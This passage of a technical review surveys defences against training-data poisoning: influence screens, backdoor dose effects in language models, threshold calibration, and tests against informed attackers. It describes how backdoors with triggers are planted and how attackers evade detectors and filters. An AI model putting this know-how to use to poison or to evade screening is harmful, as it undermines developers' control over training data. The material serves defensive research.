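All the screens in that test assess the text itself. An influence score instead estimates how much each sample changed the model, so it could expose poison that reads normally. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) applied influence scores to models that summarise documents in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*. Each of their poisoned samples paired a document with a summary that reversed its sentiment, added toxic language, changed a fact or introduced a social bias.

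The screen works in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the suspect data.
2. Estimate how strongly each training sample affected the model's errors on 1,000 clean documents.
3. Keep the 20% of samples with the most influence.
4. Check each of these for the four kinds of damage, for example by comparing the sentiment of the summary with that of the document, and flag any that fail a check.

Computing the scores took 14 minutes for the smaller models and about three hours for the larger ones. The fine-tuning sets had at most 30,000 samples, so the larger models took at least a third of a second per sample. The method is practical for fine-tuning, but 260 million pretraining documents at that speed would take almost three years on one graphics card.

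With 10% of the data poisoned, Thota and Nilizadeh report catching 90.4% of the poisoned samples with a precision of 89.2%. When they spread the poison evenly over samples with high, medium and low influence, the catch rate fell to 73.8% and the precision to 84.6%. In a set of 10,000 samples with 1,000 poisoned, the screen would miss 96 poisoned samples in the first case and 262 in the second, and discard between 100 and 140 clean samples in each.

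The true catch rates may be lower than reported. In the paper's detailed results, the top 20% contained between 71% and 86% of the poison, depending on the model and the attack, and the later checks cannot recover poison outside that group. Yet the reported catch rates are higher than these shares for every model and attack. They probably cover only the poison that reached the last step, in which case the screen caught between 60% and 80% of all the poison in the standard tests.

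The last step also limits the screen to damage the builder has thought of. A summary that subtly promoted a product could greatly influence the model and still pass all four checks.

### Whether the number or the share of poisons matters

Souly and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, but Draganov and colleagues found that it depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, 2,000 poisoned samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, also relate the damage to the poisoned share, *ε*. They found that a model's perplexity on clean text rises by roughly $C\varepsilon^a$, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

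These studies measure different effects. Halder and colleagues measure the general loss of quality, and Draganov and colleagues' main attack creates a preference that appears without any trigger. In both cases clean samples train the model toward the opposite behavior, so their proportion should matter. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger, and clean text without the trigger does little to undo the effect of the poison.

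Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned a small language model on 5,000 poisoned samples intended to make it answer in German whenever the user was called Michael, but it never did. When they added 100,000 clean samples of the same kind, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. When they fixed the dataset at 30,000 samples, the effect peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the samples poisoned and was zero with all of them poisoned.

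Their explanation is that the poisoned samples always combine a task with the trigger, so the model cannot tell which of the two calls for German. Clean samples show the same task without the trigger and settle the question. A simple statistical model expresses this as

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

*L* is the share of the planted behaviour that appears after the trigger, and *n<sub>p</sub>* and *n<sub>c</sub>* are the numbers of poisoned and clean samples. The value *q*, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisons alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean samples raises *L* to 0.76. With 100 poisons and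 the same clean data, *L* is 0.06.

In this model, the number of poisons limits how well the backdoor can work, and the clean data determine how close it comes to that limit. That would explain why both can seem decisive. The formula is only a rough guide because it cannot account for cases in which a very large number of poisons worked without clean data.

Builders should test suspect data in the mixture that the learner will train on. If a builder fine-tuned a model on a new batch alone, saw nothing wrong and added the batch to the main dataset, that addition could create the backdoor. An imperfect screen of a heavily poisoned dataset might have the same effect if the builder replaced the removed samples with clean ones.

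### Tracing sources and auditing the trained model

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining records of where data came from with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model, because even a judge that was told the target and the method found almost nothing suspicious in the individual answers. Records of who supplied a sample provide separate evidence, which an attacker cannot hide by writing more natural text.

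Graf and colleagues suggest several ways to use such evidence in pretraining. Developers could remove readers' comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find text added later. Clarke and colleagues propose removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive prompt template, before mixing data, so that the model cannot learn them as triggers. Neither group has tested its proposals.

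An audit can find damage that isn't visible in any single sample. When Draganov and colleagues asked the poisoned models about their favourite things, another model judged that something was wrong in every case, compared with 30% of the time for a clean model. Petri, an automated auditing tool, barely distinguished the poisoned models from the clean one. Both approaches had trouble with the backdoored models.

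Thota and Nilizadeh's audit measures how much more often a model leaves a document's opening sentences out of its summaries after those sentences are slightly edited. Clean models scored 3.0 on average. When the researchers spread the poison to weaken the influence screen, the poisoned models averaged 8.1, and a threshold of 7.5 still caught all of them. The audit works because their poison has no trigger and affects ordinary summaries.

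A builder who fine-tunes a model can also compare it with the version from before fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) samples up to 90 answers per task from each version and looks for phrases of up to six words that recur in the new answers and never appear in the old ones. This method suits poison that makes a model repeat a name or slogan. It would be less likely to find a preference expressed in varied wording or a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test prompts.

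An audit that finds a problem does not identify the samples responsible. If the builder has recorded the source of every sample, they can retrain several times, leaving out one supplier's data each time, and see when the problem disappears, much as Baracaldo and colleagues did with groups of devices. Without those records, they may have to discard the whole dataset.

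## Setting the threshold and reading reported accuracy

Nearly every screen described so far gives each sample a score and flags those beyond some threshold. How well a threshold works depends on how much poison the data contain, which a builder seldom knows. Published accuracy figures also depend on that amount, and many come from test sets with far more poison than real data would have.

### How rare poison changes the figures

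Suppose a builder screens 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, with a catch rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The screen flags about 238 poisons and 100,000 clean documents, and about 12 poisons get through. If *r* is the poisoning rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, precision is

$$\frac{c\,r}{c\,r + f(1-r)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.000025}{0.95 \times 0.000025 + 0.01 \times 0.999975} \approx 0.24\%$$

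Only about one flagged document in 420 is poisoned.

Researchers often test screens on equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples, as Chen and colleagues did when they checked the threshold of De-Pois. The table shows how the example screen would perform at different poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | Precision | Accuracy of the screen | Accuracy of letting everything through |
|---|---|---|---|
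| 50% | 99% | 97.0% | 50.0% |
| 1% | 49% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 8.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.0025% (the example) | 0.24% | 99.0% | 99.998% |

The screen's accuracy is almost perfect on the half-poisoned set and even higher on the 10 million documents, but a screen that flagged nothing would be more accurate there. Accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the test set is poisoned. The low poisoning rates in the table are realistic, since Hu and colleagues tested pretraining backdoors at 0.1% and below.

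Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most machine-learning detectors in that field still raise false alarms on about one harmless event in 100, and few get down to one in 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found unsuitable performance measures in more than half.

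The screen in the example would need a false alarm rate of about one in 42,000 for half of the documents it flags to be poisoned. Low precision matters mainly when data are scarce or when people have to check the flagged documents.

### What a catch rate costs the attacker

If an attacker inserts *m* poisons, (1 − *c*)*m* of them get through on average. An attacker who needs *n* poisons in the training data must therefore insert

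$$m = \frac{n}{1-c}$$

At a catch rate of 95%, the attacker needs 20 times as much poison as without a screen. To get 250 documents through, which was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests, they would have to insert 5,000. The factor is 2 at a catch rate of 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Going from 95% to 99% multiplies the poison needed by five, as much as going from no screen to 80%.

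Whether having to send 20 times as much poisoned data stops an attacker depends on what limits them. Someone buying the expired domains behind LAION-400M would have paid only $1,200 instead of $60, at the same price per image. Someone with a few user accounts or one compromised sensor may be unable to send that much.

The formula assumes that the screen catches every poison with the same probability, however many there are. Copies of one document will probably all pass or all fail, so an attacker who finds a version that passes can repeat it. But a screen that compares samples with one another can detect a larger batch more easily. If the attack needs only one image, the formula adds little, and one attempt in 20 succeeds.

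### Re-reading the results of De-Pois

Chen and colleagues report the accuracy, recall and F1 score of De-Pois, but no catch rate or false alarm rate. Recall depends on which class counts as positive, and they do not specify whether that is the clean samples or the poisoned ones. It can usually be worked out from the three figures together. The calculation below is a reconstruction from their table, not a result they report.

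Their main comparison has one poisoned sample for every five clean ones, so clean samples make up five sixths of the data. On house prices, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.838, a recall of 0.980 and an F1 score of 0.910. If it had caught 98% of the poison, an accuracy of 0.838 would imply so many false alarms that F1 would be only 0.67. If it instead recognised 98% of the clean samples, F1 comes out at 0.910, as reported. Accuracy is then five sixths of the recall plus one sixth of the catch rate, which gives

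$$c = 6 \times 0.838 - 5 \times 0.980 = 0.128$$

De-Pois would have caught about 13% of the poison. Labeling every sample clean would have given an accuracy of 0.833 and an F1 of 0.909, almost the same as De-Pois's scores. The table shows the same calculation for all four attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy | Recall | F1 reported | F1 if "positive" means clean | Implied catch rate | Implied false alarm rate |
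|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered house prices | 0.838 | 0.980 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 13% | 2.0% |
| Clean-label poison, CIFAR-10 | 0.869 | 0.938 | 0.923 | 0.923 | 52% | 6.2% |
| Flipped labels, Fourclass | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 80% | 4.6% |
| Poison from a generative network (pGAN), CIFAR-10 | 0.783 | 0.711 | 0.703 | 0.845 | 114% | – |

These catch rates are rough. Chen and colleagues report a spread of 0.03 for the accuracy and recall in the first two rows, and a change of 0.03 in accuracy alone moves the implied catch rate by 18 points. However, the house-price result was similar when they repeated the experiment with six sizes of trusted set. Accuracy was always between 0.832 and 0.840, and the implied catch rate ranged from 3% to 20%.

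The pGAN row does not fit, because it would mean the screen caught 114% of the poison, which is impossible. Treating the poisoned samples as the positive class does not make the row consistent either, so its figures may come from a different mix of data or contain an error. The paper's printed F1 formula is also wrong, since it cannot give a score above 0.25.

Accuracy also understates the difference between two screens. On the clean-label attack, Deep k-NN was only four points more accurate than De-Pois, but the same calculation gives it a catch rate of about 83%, against 52% for De-Pois. Deep k-NN's F1 score fits this calculation a little less exactly. At these catch rates, an attacker would need to add about six times as much poison against Deep k-NN, and about twice as much against De-Pois, to get the same amount through as with no screen.

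### Calibrating on held-out clean data

Builders rarely have enough known poison to set a threshold from it, and the next attack may look different anyway. Clean samples are easier to find, and they are enough to control the false alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe a method that works with any screen that produces a score. The builder sets aside *n* clean samples that the screen has not trained on and scores them. Each new sample *x* then gets the value

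$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out samples that score at least as suspicious as } x}{n+1}$$

If the builder flags every sample with a *p* of 1% or less, the false alarm rate is at most 1% on average. This threshold, unlike the one in De-Pois, does not require the scores to follow a normal distribution.

With *n* held-out samples, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 samples, and a rate of one in 42,000 requires about 42,000. With fewer, the screen cannot flag anything. *IDEA* (2026), a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses an equivalent rule and sets the threshold to infinity when there are too few samples.

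The guarantee holds on average over many possible held-out sets, but a builder has only one. With 99 samples and a 1% target, about one builder in seven would have a true false alarm rate above 2%. With 1,000 samples, about one in 200 would. Bates and colleagues also offer a stricter version that lets the builder choose in advance the chance that the true rate exceeds the target, but it catches somewhat less poison.

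They also show how to limit the share of flagged samples that are clean. The builder chooses an acceptable share *α*, sorts the *p* values of all *m* new samples from smallest to largest, and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th value is at most *αk*/*m*. Flagging the first *k* samples keeps the expected share of false flags at or below *α*. In the example with 10 million documents, a limit of 10% would require nearly 400,000 held-out clean documents. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) adds upper limits on the share of false flags that hold for many thresholds at once, so a builder can compare thresholds before choosing one.

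All of this requires the held-out samples to resemble the clean data that will arrive later, which can fail in several ways:

- The held-out samples are also training samples. A screen tends to find familiar samples more normal than new ones, so the threshold comes out too strict. Chen and colleagues calibrated De-Pois on the same enlarged set that they had trained it on, which may be why its implied false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 is 6.2% when its cutoff should give 2.5%.
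- Related samples end up on both sides of the split. *IDEA* avoids this by keeping all the data from one application together, and a builder with web data could do the same with domains.
- The data change. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested filters for the documents that a language model retrieves while answering a question. A filter called DRS aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% and had one of 10.3%, while a perplexity filter with the same target had 0.3%.
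- The held-out set contains poison. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually makes the threshold too lenient, so the screen misses real outliers. Shire and Kim's ten planted prompts worked in the same way.

A threshold tuned on the test data will also look better than it is, as *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* warns. Tuning and final testing must use separate samples.

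### Weighing the two kinds of error

Calibration tells a builder how to reach a false alarm rate, but not which rate to choose. Kumar and Sahaym use a standard rule from decision theory. Suppose a sample has probability *q* of being poisoned. Letting it through costs *q* × *M* on average, where *M* is the cost of missing a poison. Dropping it costs (1 − *q*) × *D*, where *D* is the cost of losing a clean sample. Dropping is cheaper when

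$$q \ge \frac{1}{1 + M/D}$$

If missing a poisoned sample is 20 times as bad as losing a clean one, the builder should drop any sample whose probability of being poisoned is above 4.8%. In the document example, the average flagged document has a 0.24% probability of being poisoned, so the screening is worthwhile if missing a poisoned document is worse than losing about 420 clean ones.

The cost rule needs real probabilities, which screens seldom provide. A classifier trained on equal numbers of clean and poisoned samples might give a document a 99% probability of being poisoned. If only one document in 40,000 is poisoned, the correct figure is about 0.25%. Kumar and Sahaym trained their scorer on data that were 34% poisoned and ran it on sets that were 9% to 75% poisoned. The rule changed no decisions in 12 of their 26 comparisons, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1.

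The rule also works poorly for training data because it counts the harm from each missed poison separately. Souly and colleagues' backdoor never worked with 100 poisoned documents, so missed poisons may do no harm until there are enough of them for the attack to work. It makes more sense to start from the number of documents an attacker could insert. If that number is 1,000 and the learner can tolerate 100, the screen needs a catch rate of at least 90%. If it is 5,000, the screen needs at least 98%.

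A builder with more data than the learner needs can tolerate a strict threshold. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested this on text about unwanted subjects rather than poison. Filtering out more text brought larger models closer to the ideal of losing only the unwanted knowledge, but it also made the models worse at the wanted subjects.

Discarding a fixed share of the data instead of setting a threshold is risky. In tests by Li and colleagues with a fifth of the data poisoned, removing a fixed 5% could catch at most a quarter of the poison and left an attack success rate of 97.6%. The rate was 4.0% when their method, TraceGuard, chose how much to remove.

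### What a test should report

The most useful single measure of a detector is the share of poison it catches at a fixed, low false alarm rate. AUC is a poor substitute because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Kumar and Sahaym made poisoned medical documents as long as ordinary ones by adding shuffled words, and their scorer still had an AUC of 0.953. It missed 98.6% of the poison at its original threshold, and 32% when the threshold was reset to give a 5% false alarm rate. Of the 21 published evaluations they surveyed, 12 did not report the false alarm rate at the threshold in use.

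A false alarm rate from a small test is uncertain, so it should come with an interval, as in *IDEA*. A screen that flags none of 300 clean samples could still have a false alarm rate of 1.2%.

Testing whether the learner is safe requires retraining it on the screened data, because the missed-detection and false-alarm rates don't measure this. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports both rates together with the poison's success rate. A test should also count the discarded samples, since two screens can leave the same attack success rate while discarding very different amounts of data, as SAGE and EPIC did.

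Retraining after removing as many samples at random as the screen removed is a useful control, because without it a reader could not tell whether the screen stopped the attack or training on less data did. Li and colleagues ran this control for the BadCLIP++ attack, which succeeded more than 87% of the time after random removal and about 4% of the time after TraceGuard.

### What to do with flagged samples

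Dropping flagged samples is the simplest choice and suits data that are easy to replace. Relabelling keeps the samples. Chen and colleagues describe label sanitization, which gives suspicious samples new labels, and DUTI, which uses trusted samples to find labels that are probably wrong and passes them to an expert. Relabelling works well for flipped labels and could also help with a stop sign that carries a trigger, since the correct label would teach the learner to ignore the trigger. Relabelling clean-label poison would only add an error, because its label is already correct.

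Human review is the most careful option, but it can be slow. At one minute each, the 100,000 flagged documents in the example would take one person about 42 working weeks, and SAGE's 897 flagged images would take about 15 hours. The accuracy of review also depends on what reviewers can see. In the trial by Zeng and colleagues, annotators were reliable only when the label was wrong.

A version of Kumar and Sahaym's cost rule adds review as a third choice, used only when it costs less than both letting the sample through and dropping it. This rules out review whenever checking a sample costs more than the sample is worth, which is true of most web text but not of medical scans.

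Checking a few flagged samples before dropping the rest can expose a bad threshold. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) did this for a filter that removes training questions too similar to test questions. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removals that reviewers checked were mistakes. The researchers had set a target precision of 90% in advance, and they chose no threshold for semantic similarity because none reached it. Checking a few samples is much less informative when poison is very rare. A reviewer who looked at 300 flagged documents from the example would have about a 50% chance of finding no poison, even though the screen had caught 95% of it.

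Builders should keep the flagged samples and a record of who supplied them, even if they never train on them. Several flagged samples from one account may reveal an attacker. But a flag is weak evidence against a person, and Li and colleagues warn that a sample's removal does not prove malicious intent.

### Rare but genuine samples

Many screens look for unusual samples, so they can also remove genuine samples that are unusual. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues measured this effect in *Like Oil and Water* (2025) by running EPIC on photographs of birds, where the smallest group was water birds on land, and of faces, where it was blond men. EPIC removed these groups at about the same rate as the poison.

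They then compared ordinary EPIC with a version that could not remove the small groups. On the faces, accuracy on the worst-served group was 55% with the protected version and 41% with ordinary EPIC. Overall accuracy was 94% with both, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem. On the birds, the loss was three to seven points, depending on the attack.

Other filters have the same problem. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a filter that protects privacy removed samples from minority groups more often and lowered accuracy on those groups. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) cites evidence that the word blocklist used to build C4, a large collection of web text, was more likely to remove pages that mention marginalised groups.

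Giving hard samples extra weight during training is a common way to help small groups, but it makes missed poison more dangerous. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested a method that trains a model once, then runs a second round of training with the misclassified samples repeated. On the faces, a backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time with this method, compared with 0.3% when they kept the poison from being repeated. Combining the method with EPIC did not solve the problem, because a threshold strict enough to stop the attack removed too much of the small group, and a looser one left poison for the second round to repeat.

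A trusted set with balanced groups might help a screen tell rare samples from poison, much as balanced classes helped SAGE. A builder who knows the groups can also calibrate a separate threshold for each, so that all groups have the same false alarm rate. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 clean samples per group. Rare groups will often get looser thresholds, which could make it easier for an attacker to hide poison in them, so people should review flagged and borderline samples from those groups first.

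## Testing a screen on other attacks, other data and an informed attacker

Clean samples are enough to set a screen's false alarm rate, but a builder has to plant poison to measure its catch rate. The result depends on the attack, the data, the amount of poison and what the attacker knows. A test should vary all four, starting with the runs that take the least work:

1. Plant poison from attacks that played no part in building the screen.
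2. Repeat the test on a second dataset that is harder to classify.
3. Repeat it at several poisoning rates, including zero.
4. Have someone who knows how the screen works try to get poison past it.

The builder should fix the screen's settings before the first test and, in each test, retrain the learner on the data the screen lets through. A screen that fails against an attacker who doesn't know about it will also fail against one who does, so an early failure makes the test against an informed attacker unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner followed this logic in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, where they re-tested ten detectors of adversarial examples, seven of which they had to rebuild because the designers had not released their code.

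### Attacks the screen has not met

Metzen and colleagues' detector branch missed many images from attacks it had not trained on. When Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the branch, it caught 99% of the images from two simple attacks. But against their own, stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of the clean images.

The text screens that Draganov and colleagues tested caught most or all of the poison from several older attacks and hardly any from a new one. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar result for malware detectors that learn from the verdicts of antivirus software. With labels from Microsoft Defender, a new attack succeeded 97.9% of the time without a defence and between 88.5% and 93.1% of the time with one. Splitting the data among five models, as in DPA, cut the success rate to 77.3% for one of the detectors. Five models can guarantee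 an answer against at most two planted samples, so a larger effect would have been surprising.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, point out that researchers usually test attacks on a single input by averaging over random targets, although some inputs are much easier to poison than others. They can identify the easier ones using only a clean model. A builder could use their method to include the most vulnerable inputs when testing a screen, since a low average attack success rate may hide a few inputs that the screen does not protect.

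### A second, harder dataset

After training on examples of the stronger attack, two of the ten detectors caught nearly all the MNIST images made with it. Grosse and colleagues' detector, which adds an "altered" class to the classifier, caught 98.5%, and Gong and colleagues' detector, a separate network, caught 98%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found that catching 70% meant also flagging 40% of the clean images. Neither Grosse's team nor Gong's had claimed that its detector worked on CIFAR-10.

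Another of the ten detectors shows how results on an easy dataset can mislead. It looks for unusual values in the directions along which clean images hardly vary. This worked on MNIST only because the digits sit in the middle and the border pixels are almost always exactly zero, while altered images had slightly brighter borders. CIFAR-10 images have no blank borders, and the detector found no difference there. Feinman and colleagues' feature-space check also worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the altered image looked more typical than the original 80% of the time.

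*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, found large differences between datasets and recommends tuning and validating a defence on several. It measures consistency as the average distance of a defence's attack success rates from their mean. For example, rates of 5%, 10% and 60% on three datasets have a mean of 25% and lie 20, 15 and 35 points from it, which gives a score of about 23. A low score is good only if the rates themselves are low, because a defence that always fails also scores zero.

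### Several poisoning rates

Some screens miss poison when there is too little of it. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), activation clustering and SCAn caught almost nothing when 0.5% of the data was poisoned. Screens can also fail when there is too much poison. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that an outlier detector called LID fell to an AUC of 0.0, the worst possible score, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Two similar detectors stayed fairly stable up to 5%.

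Testing at a single poisoning rate can make a defence look good because poison is often easier to find at a high rate, while at a low rate the attack may hardly work even without a defence. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested detectors of backdoored models at low poisoning rates and got much lower detection rates than the original papers, which had used far more poison. *SoK* criticises researchers for often choosing low poisoning rates arbitrarily. Running the attack without the defence at every poisoning rate shows how much of the success is due to the defence.

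Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, tested each attack at up to six poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. They left out rates at which an attack no longer worked, so two of the attacks started at 1% or 2%. They stopped at 5% for clean-label attacks because a higher rate could have poisoned the entire target class. Their screen caught nearly all the poison from most attacks across the whole range, but did slightly worse at 0.1% against four attacks and at high rates against one. A builder can choose a range in the same way, from the lowest rate at which the attack works to the highest an attacker could plausibly reach.

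### Defences that do more harm than none

The run without poison is there because a screen can damage the learner by itself. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, measured this by comparing the learner's error with and without a defence:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{E_{\text{no defence}} - E_{\text{defence}}}{E_{\text{no defence}}} \times 100\%$$

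If the error is 0.20 without a defence and 0.25 with one, the gain is −25%, so the builder would have been better off without the defence.

One study tested defences on four poisoned regression datasets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. The attacker did not know which defence was in use but could give up some damage to make the poison harder to detect. The defences included TRIM, which keeps the part of the data that a model fits best, and Huber regression, which gives outliers less weight. Against attacks aimed purely at damage, some defences helped only while poison made up less than about 15% of the data, and increased the error above that level. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences increased the error.

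The stealthiest attacks also did the least damage, so the defences probably caused much of that negative gain by discarding or ignoring clean data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that large amounts of poison cause a different problem, by pulling the model so close to the poisoned points that the clean points have larger errors. A defence that removes the points with the largest errors then removes clean data. In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poison when the poisoning rate reached about 24%, even though it was given the exact number of poisoned points.

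The paper's own defence, BayesClean, uses a model that estimates its uncertainty along with its answer, and it rejects points that lie too far outside the expected range. It does not need to know the poisoning rate. It did better than most of the other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was poisoned, and about as well at low rates.

### An attacker who knows the screen

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the detectors with full knowledge of how they worked. In the table, "extra distortion" is how much more the attacker had to change an image, in straight-line distance, than with no detector. The dropout detector, also by Feinman and colleagues, runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags images for which the answers vary.

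| Detector | Data | Catch rate, attacker unaware | Success of informed attacker | Extra distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse's extra class | MNIST | 98.5% | 100% | 10% |
| Gong's separate network | MNIST | 98% | 100% | 13% |
| Metzen's branch | CIFAR-10 | 81% | – | 34% |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | 98% | About 400% |

They give no success rate for Metzen's branch but describe it as completely defeated. The dropout detector held up best, though on CIFAR-10 even five times the usual distortion was too small to see. It still caught 60% of the images in their first informed attack, and only a revised attack reached 98% success. A builder who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector resists informed attackers.

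Keeping a detector's details secret helped little. In one test, the attacker knew how Grosse's detector worked but had to train a copy on different data. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time, as often as against an unprotected classifier, with 4% more distortion.

All ten detectors protect a classifier that has already been trained. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) ran the equivalent test on five filters for training data, each of which removed the most unusual 5% of every class. One filter measured the distance to a sample's nearest neighbours, and another trained a model on the suspect data and dropped the samples it fitted worst. The attacker could add poisoned samples numbering 3% of the clean ones, or 2.9% of the total, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. For each dataset, the table shows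 the learner's error after the strongest reported attack, with the tested filter that limited the damage most.

| Data | Error without poison | Error with poison and filter |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, only 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Hardly changed |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1.3% | 8% |
| MNIST, all ten digits | 7.5% | 13.7% |
| Enron emails, spam or not | 2.9% | 23.7% |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 29.2% |

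None of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters, so testing only those attacks would have made the filters look sound. Testing only on the dataset of 1s and 7s would have been just as reassuring. Earlier work had proved that two of the filters limit the damage from small amounts of poison on that dataset.

Their attacker had unusual advantages, including the clean training data, the test set and the learner's training method. The learners were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker aimed to lower overall accuracy, which routine monitoring would probably reveal. When the learner trained slightly differently than the attacker expected, only one of the five filters, the one that dropped badly fitted samples, reduced the damage considerably.

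Models that keep learning face the same threat. Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, altered a small share of the records that simulated robots use to update their predictions of what their actions will do. The robots then performed much worse, and the filters tested, which were general ones not adapted to the attack, missed the poison.

### The attack on De-Pois

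Anani, Ghanem and Abdel Khaliq (2022), in *Breaking the De-Pois Poisoning Defense*, tested an informed attacker against De-Pois on MNIST. They counted an altered image as handled correctly if the screen rejected it, or if the screen passed it and the classifier still recognised the digit. This accuracy fell to 0.21 when the attacker had direct access to the screen and the classifier, and to 0.27 when the attacker had only imitations trained on their outputs. The screen rejected 21% of the altered images in both cases.

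These figures are weaker evidence against De-Pois than they appear. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.7, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be obvious to anyone who looked. At this setting, an attack that ignored the screen already lowered the accuracy to about 0.35, so most of the drop did not depend on knowing about De-Pois. Anani and colleagues also tested only whether an already trained classifier misread the images that got through, and never trained a model on them. The images are therefore adversarial examples that can fool the screen, but their success rate as poison after retraining is still unknown.

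### Who should play the attacker

Designers sometimes attack their own defences. Thota and Nilizadeh tried several ways around their influence screen. Spreading the poison over samples with different influence weakened the screen most. Mixing four kinds of damage lowered the reported catch rate from 90.4% to 85.9%.

An attack devised by a screen's own designer may be weaker than a real one. *Localize-and-Detect* fixed its evasive attacks before settling the detector's final rule, so the simulated attacker could not know that rule. The paper notes that an attacker who knew it might get further. A builder should give the screen's code and threshold to someone who did not design it, and allow time for more than one attempt to evade it.

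### The proof that effective poisoning can be detected

These results suggest that defenders cannot stay ahead of attackers because, as Li and colleagues put it, an attacker can suppress whatever feature a detector relies on. Theory partly supports this. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) showed that nobody can tell a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the structure of the data. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no detector can work against every attacker without information about them, unless there are very few possible inputs, though they add that detection can still work in specific situations.

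In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues argue that poisoning cannot work without leaving evidence. They use a conformal *p* value, which is high when a label fits an input about as well as the labels in a reference dataset fit theirs. For an altered input *x*, let $p_D$ be the value measured against clean data and $p_P$ the value measured against the poisoned data. If the true label is *y* and the attacker's label is *t*, the attack is effective at level *r* when

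$$p_D(x,t) < \min\big(r,\; p_D(x,y)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\ell \neq t}\, p_P(x,\ell) \le r < p_P(x,t)$$

The attacker's label fits badly when judged by the clean data, and worse than the true label, but it is the only label that fits when judged by the poisoned data. The values below are invented for a stop sign with a trigger, and *r* is 0.05.

| Label | Value against clean data | Value against poisoned data | Smaller of the two |
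|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed limit (attacker's label) | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Give way | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The test takes the largest number in the last column, here 0.02. Since this is below 0.05, no label fits both datasets, and the test flags the input. If both datasets were independent clean samples from the same source, it would flag an input at most 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time.

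The proof is short because an attack is defined as effective only if the two datasets lead to confident and contradictory answers, which is exactly what the test checks for. The 9.75% is a limit on false alarms. The test can still miss an attack that often succeeds without meeting the definition on every input, as the experiments with a small patch show. "Missed" is the share of 500 new images with the patch that the test failed to flag.

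| Poisoning rate | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: missed | Traffic signs: attack success | Traffic signs: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48% | 2% | 99.7% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 88% | 27.5% |
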